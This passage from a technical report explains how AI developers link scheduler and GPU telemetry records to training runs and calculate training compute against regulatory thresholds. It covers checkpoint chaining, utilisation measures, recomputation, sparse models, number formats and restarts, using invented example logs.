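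Princeton University's *What is Jobstats?* lists Harvard, MIT, Yale and the company laboratory NAVER LABS Europe among the system's users. Jobstats is therefore well tested for the second step of the procedure, though on clusters much smaller than the example run's. It does not record which model a job trained, and its GPU measurements do not work on clusters where several jobs share one chip.

Chip makers supply similar tools. NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* explains how its Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds up energy, activity and memory use over all the GPUs in a job. DCGM can follow individual programs, but a job may start many, and it cannot always match them to the job. A script therefore has to signal DCGM when each job starts and stops. NVIDIA recommends labelling the recording with a unique identifier such as the job number.

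All these methods depend on small scripts that can fail without stopping the training. In an example from AMD's *Slurm integration*, the setting that normally identifies a job's chips is empty on AMD hardware, so the script must fall back on a different one. If an administrator leaves out the fallback, the readings still arrive, but without job numbers.

### Inferring a missing identifier

Some jobs will lack an identifier however strict the rules are, because engineers restart runs by hand or use old scripts. Checkpoints can still link these jobs to their run. If the developer records which checkpoints each job read and wrote, those records connect the jobs in a chain from the first one to the finished model.

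Suppose an unlabelled job started from a checkpoint of run R, and a labelled job in run R later continued from a checkpoint that the unlabelled job wrote. The unlabelled job must be part of run R, because the run's later weights were built on the weights it produced. If no labelled job in run R continued from its checkpoints, the unlabelled job might be a branch, a stage of fine-tuning or a test. The developer can link it to the model but should not add it to the run until someone has confirmed what it was. In either case, the record should show that the match is an inference and give the evidence for it.

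If the training program saved no metadata, Slurm's records may still contain the checkpoint's file path. The sacct command can print a job's working directory and the full command used to submit it. It can also print the job's script and settings, but only if an administrator had configured Slurm, before the job ran, to store them.

### An example with six log rows

The invented rows below cover about 13 days in the middle of the example run's pretraining. Times are in hours from the start of the period. Each checkpoint is named for the number of tokens the model has been trained on so far, so "24T" is the checkpoint after 24 trillion tokens. The cluster has more chips than the 25,000 that pretraining uses.

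| Job | User | Chips | Start | End | Exit state | Run identifier | Checkpoint read | Last checkpoint written | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101, first attempt | ana | 25,000 | 0 | 100 | Server failure | EX-P1 | 21T | 24T | 2,500,000 |
| 4101, second attempt | ana | 25,000 | 101 | 151 | Cancelled | EX-P1 | 24T | 25.5T | 1,250,000 |
| 4118 | ben | 25,000 | 153 | 253 | Out of time | None | 25.5T | 28.5T | 2,500,000 |
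| 4120 | eval-service | 1,000 | 160 | 180 | Completed | EX-E1 | 25.5T | None | 20,000 |
| 4122 | batch-service | 2,000 | 200 | 230 | Completed | None | No record | No record | 60,000 |
| 4126 | ana | 25,000 | 254 | 304 | Cancelled | EX-P1 | 28.5T | 30T | 1,250,000 |

In the register, EX-P1 is the pretraining run and EX-E1 is a set of tests on the same model. These identifiers match four of the six rows, which total 5,000,000 chip-hours of pretraining and 20,000 of testing.

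Job 4118 has no identifier, but it belongs to EX-P1 because it started from the 25.5T checkpoint that job 4101 wrote, and job 4126 continued from the 28.5T checkpoint that job 4118 wrote. The token count supports this. At the example run's usual speed, 25,000 chips process 3×10^10 tokens an hour, so 100 hours should add 3 trillion tokens, which is the difference between the two checkpoints. Job 4120 also read the 25.5T checkpoint but trained nothing, so a developer that linked jobs only by the checkpoints they read could have counted a test as pretraining.

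An automated service submitted job 4122 without metadata, so nothing connects it to a training run. Telemetry might show that its chips were busy, but the job stays on the unmatched list until someone finds out which team asked the service to run it.

The final figures are 7,500,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 20,000 for tests and 60,000 unmatched. The unmatched job, 4122, is one of six rows but accounts for only 0.8 per cent of the chip-hours. Without the checkpoint evidence, 34 per cent would have been unmatched. Even at peak speed, the chips in job 4122 could have performed at most about 2.2×10^23 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the 10^26 threshold. That is too little to affect the example run's position relative to the threshold, but it exceeds the EU's 10^23 indicator, so the job could in principle have trained a separate small general-purpose model.

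### Measuring how much matched

As the example shows, a developer should measure its success in linking jobs to runs by chip-hours rather than by number of jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, found that more than 90 per cent of jobs used less than one server and accounted for less than 10 per cent of GPU time. Jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 66 per cent of GPU time on one cluster and more than 52 per cent on the other. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models, where the longest jobs came mostly from continued pretraining. It makes sense to match the largest jobs first, since a few thousand of them may cover most of the computation.

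The match rate can also change over time. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) joined two sets of records from a public log of 17 clusters and matched 47.1 per cent of 77.8 million entries, which covered 58.8 per cent of GPU-hours. In the last 75 days of the log, however, it matched all but about 109 GPU-hours out of 252 million, so part of the analysis uses only those days. A developer can't discard a poorly matched period, because a model's total has to include every month of its training. If it calculates the match rate each week, it can find a gap while the engineers still remember what they ran.

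### Common failures

Free-text names are unreliable because one run may appear under several names, such as "main_v3", "main_v3_fix" and "final", and two teams may both use "test". The developer can detect both problems by comparing the names with the checkpoints. If jobs with the same name start from the checkpoints of different models, the name cannot serve as an identifier.

Companies often have software that submits jobs on behalf of many teams, and the scheduler then logs the software's shared service account as the user instead of the person who requested the job. The typical sign is a single user whose jobs train several unrelated models at once. The software can fix this by copying the run identifier and the engineer's name from each request to the job it submits.

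If GPU readings and scheduler records use different clocks, readings can be assigned to the wrong job. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, found such a mismatch in the public records of a 448-GPU cluster at MIT. The GPU readings were in US Eastern time, while the scheduler used Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). They matched the starts and ends of jobs and found a gap of five hours until 14 March 2021 and four hours afterwards, so a five-hour correction for the whole year would have been wrong for most of it.

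Such an error makes chips look idle at the start of a job and busy after it has ended, or busy before it starts and idle at its end. In a 100-hour job, a five-hour shift would assign 5 per cent of the readings to the wrong job or to none. After correcting the times, Yao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs with readings to the number the scheduler had assigned. The ratio had a median of 1.00 and was at least 0.86 in 90 per cent of minutes. This check is useful for any developer, and it shows that readings can be missing even when the clocks agree. By default, sacct prints times without a time zone, so the developer should convert all records to UTC before joining them.

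One allocation may host several experiments. An engineer might reserve 1,000 chips for a week and try six ideas in turn, which the scheduler logs as a single job. The sign is a job that writes checkpoints for unrelated runs. Slurm keeps a separate entry for each step, meaning each program that the engineer launches through Slurm within the job, so the developer can divide the chip-hours if every experiment was its own step. Otherwise it has to rely on the start and end times in the training program's log. (Several jobs that use one chip at the same time are a different problem, which needs a different solution.)

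A job may also hold chips without computing anything. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined 40 million job records from Alibaba and found that 52.7 per cent of the jobs never became ready to run, although nearly all had been assigned to machines with enough GPUs. The figure is a share of records, so the share of GPU-hours could be quite different. A developer should still match these jobs to runs, since an unexplained block of chip-hours looks suspicious, but the telemetry will show that the jobs contributed no computation.

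### Requeued jobs and default reports

When a server fails, Slurm can requeue the job, putting it back in the queue to run again under the same number. By default, Slurm's sacct report then shows only the latest attempt, so earlier attempts are easy to overlook. SchedMD's support ticket *Node used for job not reflected in sacct* demonstrates this with test job 8573, which started on a server called node10. A support engineer requeued the job, it ran again on node11, and the default report listed only node11.

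In the invented log, the default report would omit the first attempt at job 4101, which accounts for a third of the pretraining total for the period. Servers fail far more often in real runs. The Meta study projects an average of 1.8 hours between failures for a job with 16,384 GPUs. When a hardware failure stops a large job on Meta's clusters, Slurm may interrupt hundreds of smaller jobs to make room for the large one to restart, so the missing attempts may belong to many models.

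The developer has to add the option "--duplicates" to see every attempt. Two signs that it was left out are a job with a restart count above zero but only one row, and telemetry from busy chips at a time when no job appears to hold them. Even the full list can be confusing, because Slurm resets the submission time when it requeues a job, and job numbers start again after they reach a maximum. Slurm also gives each attempt an identifier called an SLUID, which is a safer key for joining records than the job number because it is unique across the whole accounting system.

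According to NVIDIA's *Job Statistics*, NVIDIA's DCGM tool will not start a new recording under a job identifier that has already been used for one. If a requeued job returns to the same server with the same identifier, the second attempt may have no statistics. The script can avoid this by adding the attempt number to the identifier.

Other defaults in sacct also make totals too low. The command covers only the current cluster and the time since midnight, and it shows ordinary users only their own jobs. Adding up monthly reports can make totals too high, because a job that runs across the end of a month appears in both months with its full length and is counted twice. The "--truncate" option prevents this by counting only the part of each job that falls within the reporting period.

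### What developers have published

Frontier laboratories have published little about how they link jobs to models. Erben and colleagues describe the companies' development processes as largely proprietary, and they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees. The procedure above therefore relies on manuals for common tools and on research from universities and smaller clusters. A large developer may have a better system for this or none at all.

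The few detailed accounts of large training clusters were written for purposes other than measuring each run's computation. The Meta study is about reliability. The study of stragglers, which are slow machines that hold up the rest of a job, covers 3,079 pretraining jobs with at least 128 GPUs each. These jobs used about half of the cluster's GPU-hours for language-model training. The study uses precise timings from inside the training program, recorded by default for 10 per cent of the steps, to explain delays, but does not report totals for each model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU pretraining cluster whose operators collect data from the scheduler, the operating system and the chips every 30 seconds to predict failures. These studies are good evidence that developers can collect the necessary records at scale, since engineers already do so to keep training fast.

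Even if a developer matches jobs to training runs well, regulators may not receive the result. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers keep the cluster specifications for each training phase, the utilisation rates, the training time, the model's architecture and the method of calculation. Their list does not include the jobs behind each figure. An auditor who received only those documents could check the multiplication but could not tell whether the developer had left out a job.

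## Calculating operations from hardware records and from the model

After matching jobs to runs, a developer knows how many chip-hours each run used and, if the training program recorded it, how many tokens the model processed. The developer can calculate operations from either figure. The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by the speed at which the chips worked, and the model method multiplies the number of tokens by the operations the model needs for each one. The European Commission accepts both methods.

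### The two formulas

The hardware method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak rate the chips achieved. N × L is simply the run's chip-hours multiplied by 3,600. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

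The model method uses the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The figure of 7.2×10^25 FLOP for the example run's pretraining came from this formula. The run uses 25,000 chips for 2,000 hours, or 7.2×10^6 seconds, so the hardware method gives

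25,000 × (7.2×10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7.2×10^25 FLOP.

The two results match exactly only because the invented chip-hours come from dividing the operations by the chips' speed. In a real run, the inputs come from different records, each with its own errors.

### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. When a token passes through the model to produce a prediction (the forward pass), the chip performs two operations per weight, multiplying the weight by one input and adding the product to a running sum.

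The program then works backwards from the error in the prediction to find how to change the weights (the backward pass). At each layer, it calculates how much the error depends on each weight, which it uses to adjust that weight, and how much the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it passes back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes four operations per weight, and the forward and backward passes together take six.

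*CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model from Meta, sets out this derivation, but the rule is older. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the same approximation, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reaches it by multiplying the two forward-pass operations by three.

The formula leaves out some operations, most of them small. Looking up a token's starting values in the model's vocabulary table takes almost no arithmetic, so the weights in that table usually don't count toward P. Updating the weights also adds little per token, because the program updates each weight only once per batch of many tokens. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, is the only omission that can become large.

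### What utilisation measures

Engineers use "utilisation" for at least four measurements, and the hardware method gives very different results depending on which one they put in the formula.

| Measurement | What it records | Effect of using it as U |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which the chip is running any program | Usually far too high |
| Tensor-core activity, adjusted for clock speed | Share of the peak rate used by the chip's matrix units, on all work | Includes recomputation and padding |
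| Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) | Operations carried out per second, repeated work included, as a share of peak | Includes recomputation |
| Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) | Operations the model's mathematics requires per second, as a share of peak | Matches rules that exclude recomputation |

Common monitoring tools display GPU utilisation, but this is the wrong figure for calculating operations, because a chip that spends most of a second waiting for data from its own memory can still be recorded as busy throughout. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared measurements from almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU. When the chips processed one example at a time, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) was about 1 per cent, but GPU utilisation was between 40 and 55 per cent. With 128 examples at a time, MFU rose to between 28 and 44 per cent and GPU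 utilisation to about 90 per cent. On the one AMD chip in the study, GPU utilisation was 100 per cent in every case, because AMD's counter only registers whether the chip is active.

If the example run's monitoring showed 90 per cent GPU utilisation (an invented reading) and an accountant used it as U, the total would be 1.62×10^26 FLOP, well above the 10^26 threshold, instead of 7.2×10^25.

Tensor-core activity is much more informative. Tensor cores are the parts of an NVIDIA chip that multiply matrices, and they do nearly all the arithmetic in training. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a measure used at NVIDIA:

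utilisation ≈ (share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active) × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

The clock speed matters because chips slow down to limit heat and power. During one long matrix multiplication, an H100 chip averaged 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for its tensor cores. It could have reached only 74 per cent of its peak rate, even with the tensor cores active in every cycle. Each reading gives the clock speed at a single instant, so the developer needs to average many readings. Pedersen and colleagues found that readings every 30 seconds were accurate enough over periods of several minutes or more.

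The measure tends to be slightly too high because chips process matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. For large matrices whose sizes fit the blocks well, this padding increased the number of operations by 2 to 3 per cent on average and by about 9 per cent at most.

### Why MFU cannot check itself

The training program normally calculates MFU as

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip).

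If a developer uses this MFU as U, the number of chips, the time and the peak rate cancel out, leaving tokens × operations per token, which is the model method again. The developer can still use the calculation to find a mistake in the logs, such as a missing job, but not a mistake in the number of operations per token.

Software can overcount operations when it calculates them from the model. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54 per cent, which made it look like one of the most efficient on NVIDIA's clusters. The chips' counters showed only 26 per cent. The model shrank its data from a width of 2,048 numbers to 512 before a large part of the calculation, but the software counted that part at full width, which inflated the operation count about threefold. In another group of jobs, the software counted every layer as the standard type, although many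 were types that need less computation. The reported MFU for those jobs was 24.5 per cent, against 15.6 per cent from the counters.

A developer that wants to use the hardware method as a check should therefore take U from the chips' counters, which also cover jobs that don't report MFU. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed NVIDIA's clusters, only about 20 per cent of the workloads reported it.

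The counters are not exact either. Pedersen and colleagues trace the large disagreements they examined to wrong formulas, but after engineers corrected the formula for the 288-GPU job, its MFU fell to 18 per cent, more than a quarter below the 26 per cent calculated from the counters.

### Recomputation

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations. Keeping all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so many programs discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. With full recomputation, the chips in effect perform the forward pass twice:

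2 (forward) + 2 (repeated forward) + 4 (backward) = 8 operations per weight and token.

Full recomputation makes the chips do a third more work than the model's mathematics requires, and the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude the extra work from training compute. If the example run used full recomputation and still took 2,000 hours, its MFU would remain 40 per cent, but its HFU would be 53 per cent. A count based on HFU would give 9.6×10^25 FLOP, just below the 10^26 threshold. The developer would have to multiply that count by 6/8 to get the regulatory figure.

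Pedersen and colleagues found a gap consistent with this arithmetic when they compared the two measures at NVIDIA for a model that generates images and videos. The training program reported an MFU of 26 per cent, while the counters showed 34 per cent. The program had ignored recomputation, and its figure rose to 33 per cent when engineers included it. The higher figure is better for monitoring how hard the chips work, but the original 26 per cent was right for the Commission's count.

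The correction is smaller when a program repeats only part of the forward pass. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's models for robots and other physical systems, puts the cost of full recomputation at roughly 33 per cent and describes a selective method that keeps the results that would take the most arithmetic to repeat for the memory they occupy. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives a formula for a method that repeats only the attention step:

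hardware operations ÷ model operations ≈ 1 + s/(6h)

where s is the number of tokens the model processes in one sequence and h is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For an invented model with a width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the chips would do about 8 per cent more work than the model requires.

The recomputation setting can also change between training stages. Reflection pretrained its open model Beam without recomputation but used full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long texts, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A developer that relies on the chips' counters therefore needs to save the setting with each job.

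### Models that use only some of their weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate groups of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. It does not use the other experts for that token, so P must be the number of active parameters.

The difference can be enormous. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The model method gives

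6 × (2.34×10^10) × (2.38×10^13) = 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

Using the total number of parameters would give 7.2×10^25 FLOP, which is about 21 times too high and above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A careless reader of the Commission's guidelines could count all of a model's parameters even when it uses only some of them for each token. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they present the formula only for some dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For other designs, the general rule is to multiply the number of forward and backward passes by the operations in each. The same error can occur with the tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for AI computing systems, which uses the number of active parameters if it is available and the total if it is not.

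Another kind of sparse model sets individual weights to zero in a regular pattern, such as two in every four, and special hardware skips the zeros. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations on non-zero weights. In the hardware method, the developer must then use the chip maker's stated peak rate for that pattern.

### Frozen weights

Engineers sometimes keep part of a model fixed while they train the rest, for example when they add image recognition to a finished language model. A frozen weight still takes part in the forward pass, and the program still passes error information back through it to earlier layers. But the program doesn't need to work out how to change the weight, which saves two operations. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen weight and six for each weight in training:

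C ≈ (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D.

(They write "active" where this version has "trainable", which is easy to confuse with the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.)

If a developer continued training the example run's model but froze 90 per cent of its weights, each token would take 8.4×10^11 operations instead of 1.2×10^12, a reduction of 30 per cent. The reduction can be larger if all the frozen layers come before the first trainable one, because the program can then stop its backward pass when it reaches them. Each frozen weight then takes only the two forward operations.

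### Long contexts

Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer, because each token is compared with more earlier tokens. *CWM* gives the number as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the sequence length, d is the width and L is the number of layers (in the hardware formula, L is the time in seconds). This assumes that each token is compared only with earlier ones, as in ordinary language models. The formula Enskat and Wiesner quote uses 12 instead of 6 because it counts every pair of tokens in both directions.

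A standard layer has about 12 × d² weights, so the ratio of attention to the rest of the work is roughly

attention ÷ weight operations ≈ S ÷ (12 × d).

For a model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4 per cent to the short formula's total at 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent at 131,072 tokens. Attention also matters for small models, which are narrow. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a study of training software written with AI, found that at 4,096 tokens attention took 26.5 per cent of the operations in a model with 130 million parameters, 18.8 per cent in one with 500 million and 15.2 per cent in one with a billion.

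The Commission's guidelines appear to misstate the condition for using the short formula. They allow it for a model whose "number of parameters" is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, but *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which they cite for the formula, applies the condition to the model's width. The Commission's wording excludes almost no models, since a model with a billion parameters would pass at a context of a hundred million tokens. Applied to width, the condition requires a width well above 10,923 for a context of 131,072 tokens.

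The number of operations used for attention depends on the length of text that tokens can attend to, which may be much shorter than the sequence. Developers often pack several documents into one sequence and prevent attention between them. Reflection did this for Beam, and attention accounted for only about 2 per cent of the operations in pretraining. The company leaves attention out of its MFU figures, including those for later training with contexts of 512,000 tokens, where attention probably accounts for a larger share of operations. Those figures may therefore understate the useful work.

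### Precision and peak rates

Chips can store numbers in different formats. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise but faster. Erben and colleagues, the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum all count each operation once, whatever the format. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

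The choice of number format can double the result of the hardware method, because a chip has a different peak rate for each format. The model method does not use the format. The table gives peak rates in units of 10^12 FLOP/s. The H100 rates come from Pedersen and colleagues, and the rates for newer chips come from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models.

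| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,978 | None |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |

The ratio between FP8 and 16-bit speeds can differ from two. In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov writes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips run FP8 at 4.4 times their BF16 rate. His first estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models assumed FP8 training, while his lower one assumes BF16, fewer chips and less training data per parameter.

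The peak rate and the utilisation must refer to the same number format. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on NVIDIA's training software, reports that H100 chips each reached 368×10^12 FLOP/s when training the DeepSeek-V3 model with FP8. That is 37 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak and 19 per cent of its FP8 peak. Multiplying either percentage by its own peak gives the right rate, but multiplying 37 per cent by the FP8 peak gives twice the real rate. The mistake is easy to make because some tools, including the one in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, always calculate MFU against the 16-bit peak.

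Doubling the example run's peak rate while leaving utilisation at 40 per cent would raise the calculated total to 1.44×10^26 FLOP. Developers can avoid this mistake by recording the chips' achieved rate in FLOP/s next to every utilisation percentage.

Many runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak rate for them:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak rate for that format).

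On an H100, a run that does half its operations in BF16 and half in FP8 has an effective peak of about 1,319×10^12 FLOP/s. The simple average of the two formats' peak rates, 1,484×10^12, is too high because the chip spends more time on the slower half.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) can change even when the training speed does not. On a run with 6,144 GPUs, NVIDIA's engineers sometimes switched from a mix of number formats to BF16 alone while looking for faults. The chips performed about as many operations per second as before, but MFU went up because the peak rate in the formula was lower. A developer that applied one average MFU and one peak rate to the whole run would miscount the operations in some periods.

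### The problem of one-bit training

Erben and colleagues depart from counting all operations equally when they discuss BitNet, a type of model whose weights take only one bit each. BitNet replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that the coefficient in the model method could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16 for large BitNet models. For a model the size of the one in the example run, that would reduce the estimate from 7.2×10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's 10^25 threshold, to 1.9×10^24 FLOP, well below it.

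The lower coefficient, 0.16, comes from energy use. One multiplication and one addition consume 7.66 picojoules in a normal 16-bit model and 0.20 picojoules in BitNet. Dividing 6 by the ratio of these figures, 38.3, gives 0.16. But an operation that needs less energy is still one operation. Removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would only halve the coefficient, to 3. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations that such a model actually performs, and in their annex they say to count all operations equally regardless of precision, so the 0.16 conflicts with their rules.

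Discounting operations for energy also conflicts with the legal texts. The Commission counts all operations equally, and California's act covers integer operations too, so there is little basis for excluding simple additions. A developer of a one-bit model should count the actual multiplications and additions in its program, without an energy discount. Whether such a model is as capable as a normal one with the same count is an open question, but a developer can't settle it by changing the unit.

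### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compare two calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The short formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent below the 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count that includes attention. Meta trained the model mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and did only about 5 per cent of the training on sequences of 131,000 tokens. Both figures are calculated from the model's design, so the comparison supports the short formula but does not test the hardware method.

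The *Beam Model Technical Report* contains enough data to apply both methods to one recent model. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, with a 16-bit peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s and an average MFU of 18 per cent. The chips spent 77 per cent of that time on training steps that survived into the final model. The hardware method therefore gives

6,144 × (1.89×10^6) × (2.25×10^15) × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6×10^24 FLOP,

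about 8 per cent more than the 3.3×10^24 from the model method. Rounding in the published MFU could explain up to 3 per cent. Because Reflection calculates MFU with the same factor of 6, the comparison mainly tests its records of chips, time and tokens.

The choice of inputs matters more than this difference. An outsider who knew the chips used, the number of days and the MFU, but not the lost time, would calculate 4.7×10^24 FLOP, 41 per cent more than the model method gives. Using the 21 per cent MFU that Reflection reports for steady operation, instead of the 18 per cent average, would raise that result by another sixth.

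The broadest comparison covers 23 models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues report an average ratio of 1.4 between the two kinds of estimate, with a spread of 0.68. They consider the results comparable and cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some inputs. The estimates are close enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, but not to place a run reliably above or below a nearby threshold, since 1.4 times the example run's 7.2×10^25 is just over 10^26. A 40 per cent difference also exceeds the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows.

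A developer with complete records should be able to estimate a run's computation more accurately than an outsider with published figures. The best evidence for this is the 608 NVIDIA jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, because their utilisation was measured by the chips' counters, independently of the model formula. In the groups of jobs with 768 GPUs or more, the average gap between the counters and the reported MFU ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, or about 2 to 12 per cent of the reported value. In the groups with 16 and 256 GPUs, the gap was around half the reported value. Large pretraining runs, which matter most for thresholds, are therefore also the easiest to measure, at least when the software counts operations correctly for their designs.

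### Utilisation figures from recent training

Without the developer's logs, anyone using the hardware method has to assume a value for U. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, and several recent figures are near or below the bottom of that range. The table's percentages for Megatron Core are the published rates divided by the chips' 16-bit peaks, which Pedersen and colleagues put at 2,500×10^12 FLOP/s for the GB200.

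| Source | Training | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Pretraining on 6,144 GB300 chips, average | 18% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Later training, 32,000-token context | 13.7% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Later training, 512,000-token context | 7.7% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 608 jobs on H100 chips, August–September 2025, average | 25.1% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 49 of those jobs, with 1,024 chips each | 35.0% |
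| Pedersen and colleagues | 9 of those jobs, with 5,888 chips each | 13.6% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3 on H100 chips | 37% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 chips | 42% |

The Megatron Core figures come from performance tests in which the software spread tokens evenly over the experts, so everyday training may be slower. Pedersen and colleagues write that NVIDIA regards 35 to 50 per cent as healthy, but a group of its large internal clusters averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks. The example run's 40 per cent is therefore achievable but optimistic for a large run in 2026. At 20 per cent, the same number of operations would take 100 million chip-hours instead of 50 million.

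The assumed utilisation can determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. In one example, the Commission takes an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, assumes 50 per cent utilisation and calculates about 10^23 FLOP, which is its indicator for a general-purpose model. At 25 per cent, the average in the NVIDIA jobs, the result would be about 5×10^22 FLOP, below the indicator.

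### Choosing a method

The model method is better suited to estimates made before training starts, because the developer has already decided on the model's size and the amount of data. The hardware method also needs a forecast of utilisation, which is harder to get right. During the run, the training program counts the tokens it processes and can update the total number of operations after every step. It can also count the tokens in each activity, so the model method makes it easier to separate one activity from another. The model method needs different coefficients where the model generates text as well as training on it, as in reinforcement learning.

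The hardware method can calculate a job's operations from its chip-hours and counters even when the job has no metadata to show what it was doing, or when the model has an unusual design for which no one has written a reliable formula. The method cannot cover work on another company's computers, such as generating answers bought from another developer's model.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a quick version of the hardware method that multiplies chip time by the peak rate and needs no utilisation figure. The result is an upper limit, because no chip can exceed its peak rate. The Forum suggests that companies may use a hardware estimate first to narrow down which models need a precise count. With the example run's chips, 10^26 FLOP takes at least 27.8 million chip-hours, so a model that has used fewer across all its stages cannot have crossed the threshold. The example run's 50 million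 chip-hours give an upper limit of 1.8×10^26 FLOP, so its developer has to do the full calculation.

The Frontier Model Forum considers the model method more precise and often preferable, but Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not require a company to disclose its model's design or dataset size. A cloud company that rents out the chips could also confirm some of the figures. Erben and colleagues acknowledge, however, that only the model method gives enough detail if a rule excludes particular activities, as the Commission's does.

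The choice is easier for a developer's own records, because the developer has the inputs for both methods. It makes sense to use the model method for the running total and to check each large run against the chips' counters, after subtracting recomputed operations from the counts. A large gap would be a reason to examine the formula and the list of jobs before relying on the total.

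## Preemptions, failures and restarts

A large training run stops and restarts many times before it finishes. Each interruption adds chip-hours to the scheduler's log that contribute nothing to the final model, so a developer who applies the hardware method to every logged hour will overestimate the total.

Sometimes the scheduler preempts a job, which means stopping it to free its chips for a more important one. Faults and code changes also stop jobs, and because the chips in a large run usually train in lockstep, a single faulty chip halts thousands of others. Once enough working chips are free, the scheduler starts the job again, and the training program loads the last checkpoint and repeats every step that came after it. (A step is one update of the weights, based on one batch of data.)

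Suppose a program saves a checkpoint every 250 steps and a chip fails at step 10,240. Training resumes from the checkpoint at step 10,000, so the chips carry out 240 steps twice, but only the second attempt affects the final model. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, gives the cost as

training time lost = steps since the last checkpoint × time per step.

Restarting also takes time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) timed each part of a restart at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Finding replacement chips took up to five minutes unless the job had spares on standby. Connecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step could then take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

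Preemption mostly affects smaller jobs, because large ones tend to have the highest priority. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, which covers 11 months and 4 million jobs at Meta, reports that preemption ended 10 per cent of the jobs on the larger cluster. One job with 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, and the scheduler preempted other jobs 548 times to make room for it. A fault in one training run can therefore cause many other runs to repeat steps.

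### Four kinds of chip-hours

A developer has to divide a run's chip-hours into four kinds to calculate its operations correctly. In the example run, the scheduler assigned 55 million chip-hours to pretraining, which interruptions lengthened from 2,000 hours to 2,200. All the figures below are invented.

| Kind | What the chips were doing | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kept steps | Training that led to the final weights | 50 million |
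| Repeated steps | Training that the run lost and had to do again | 1 million |
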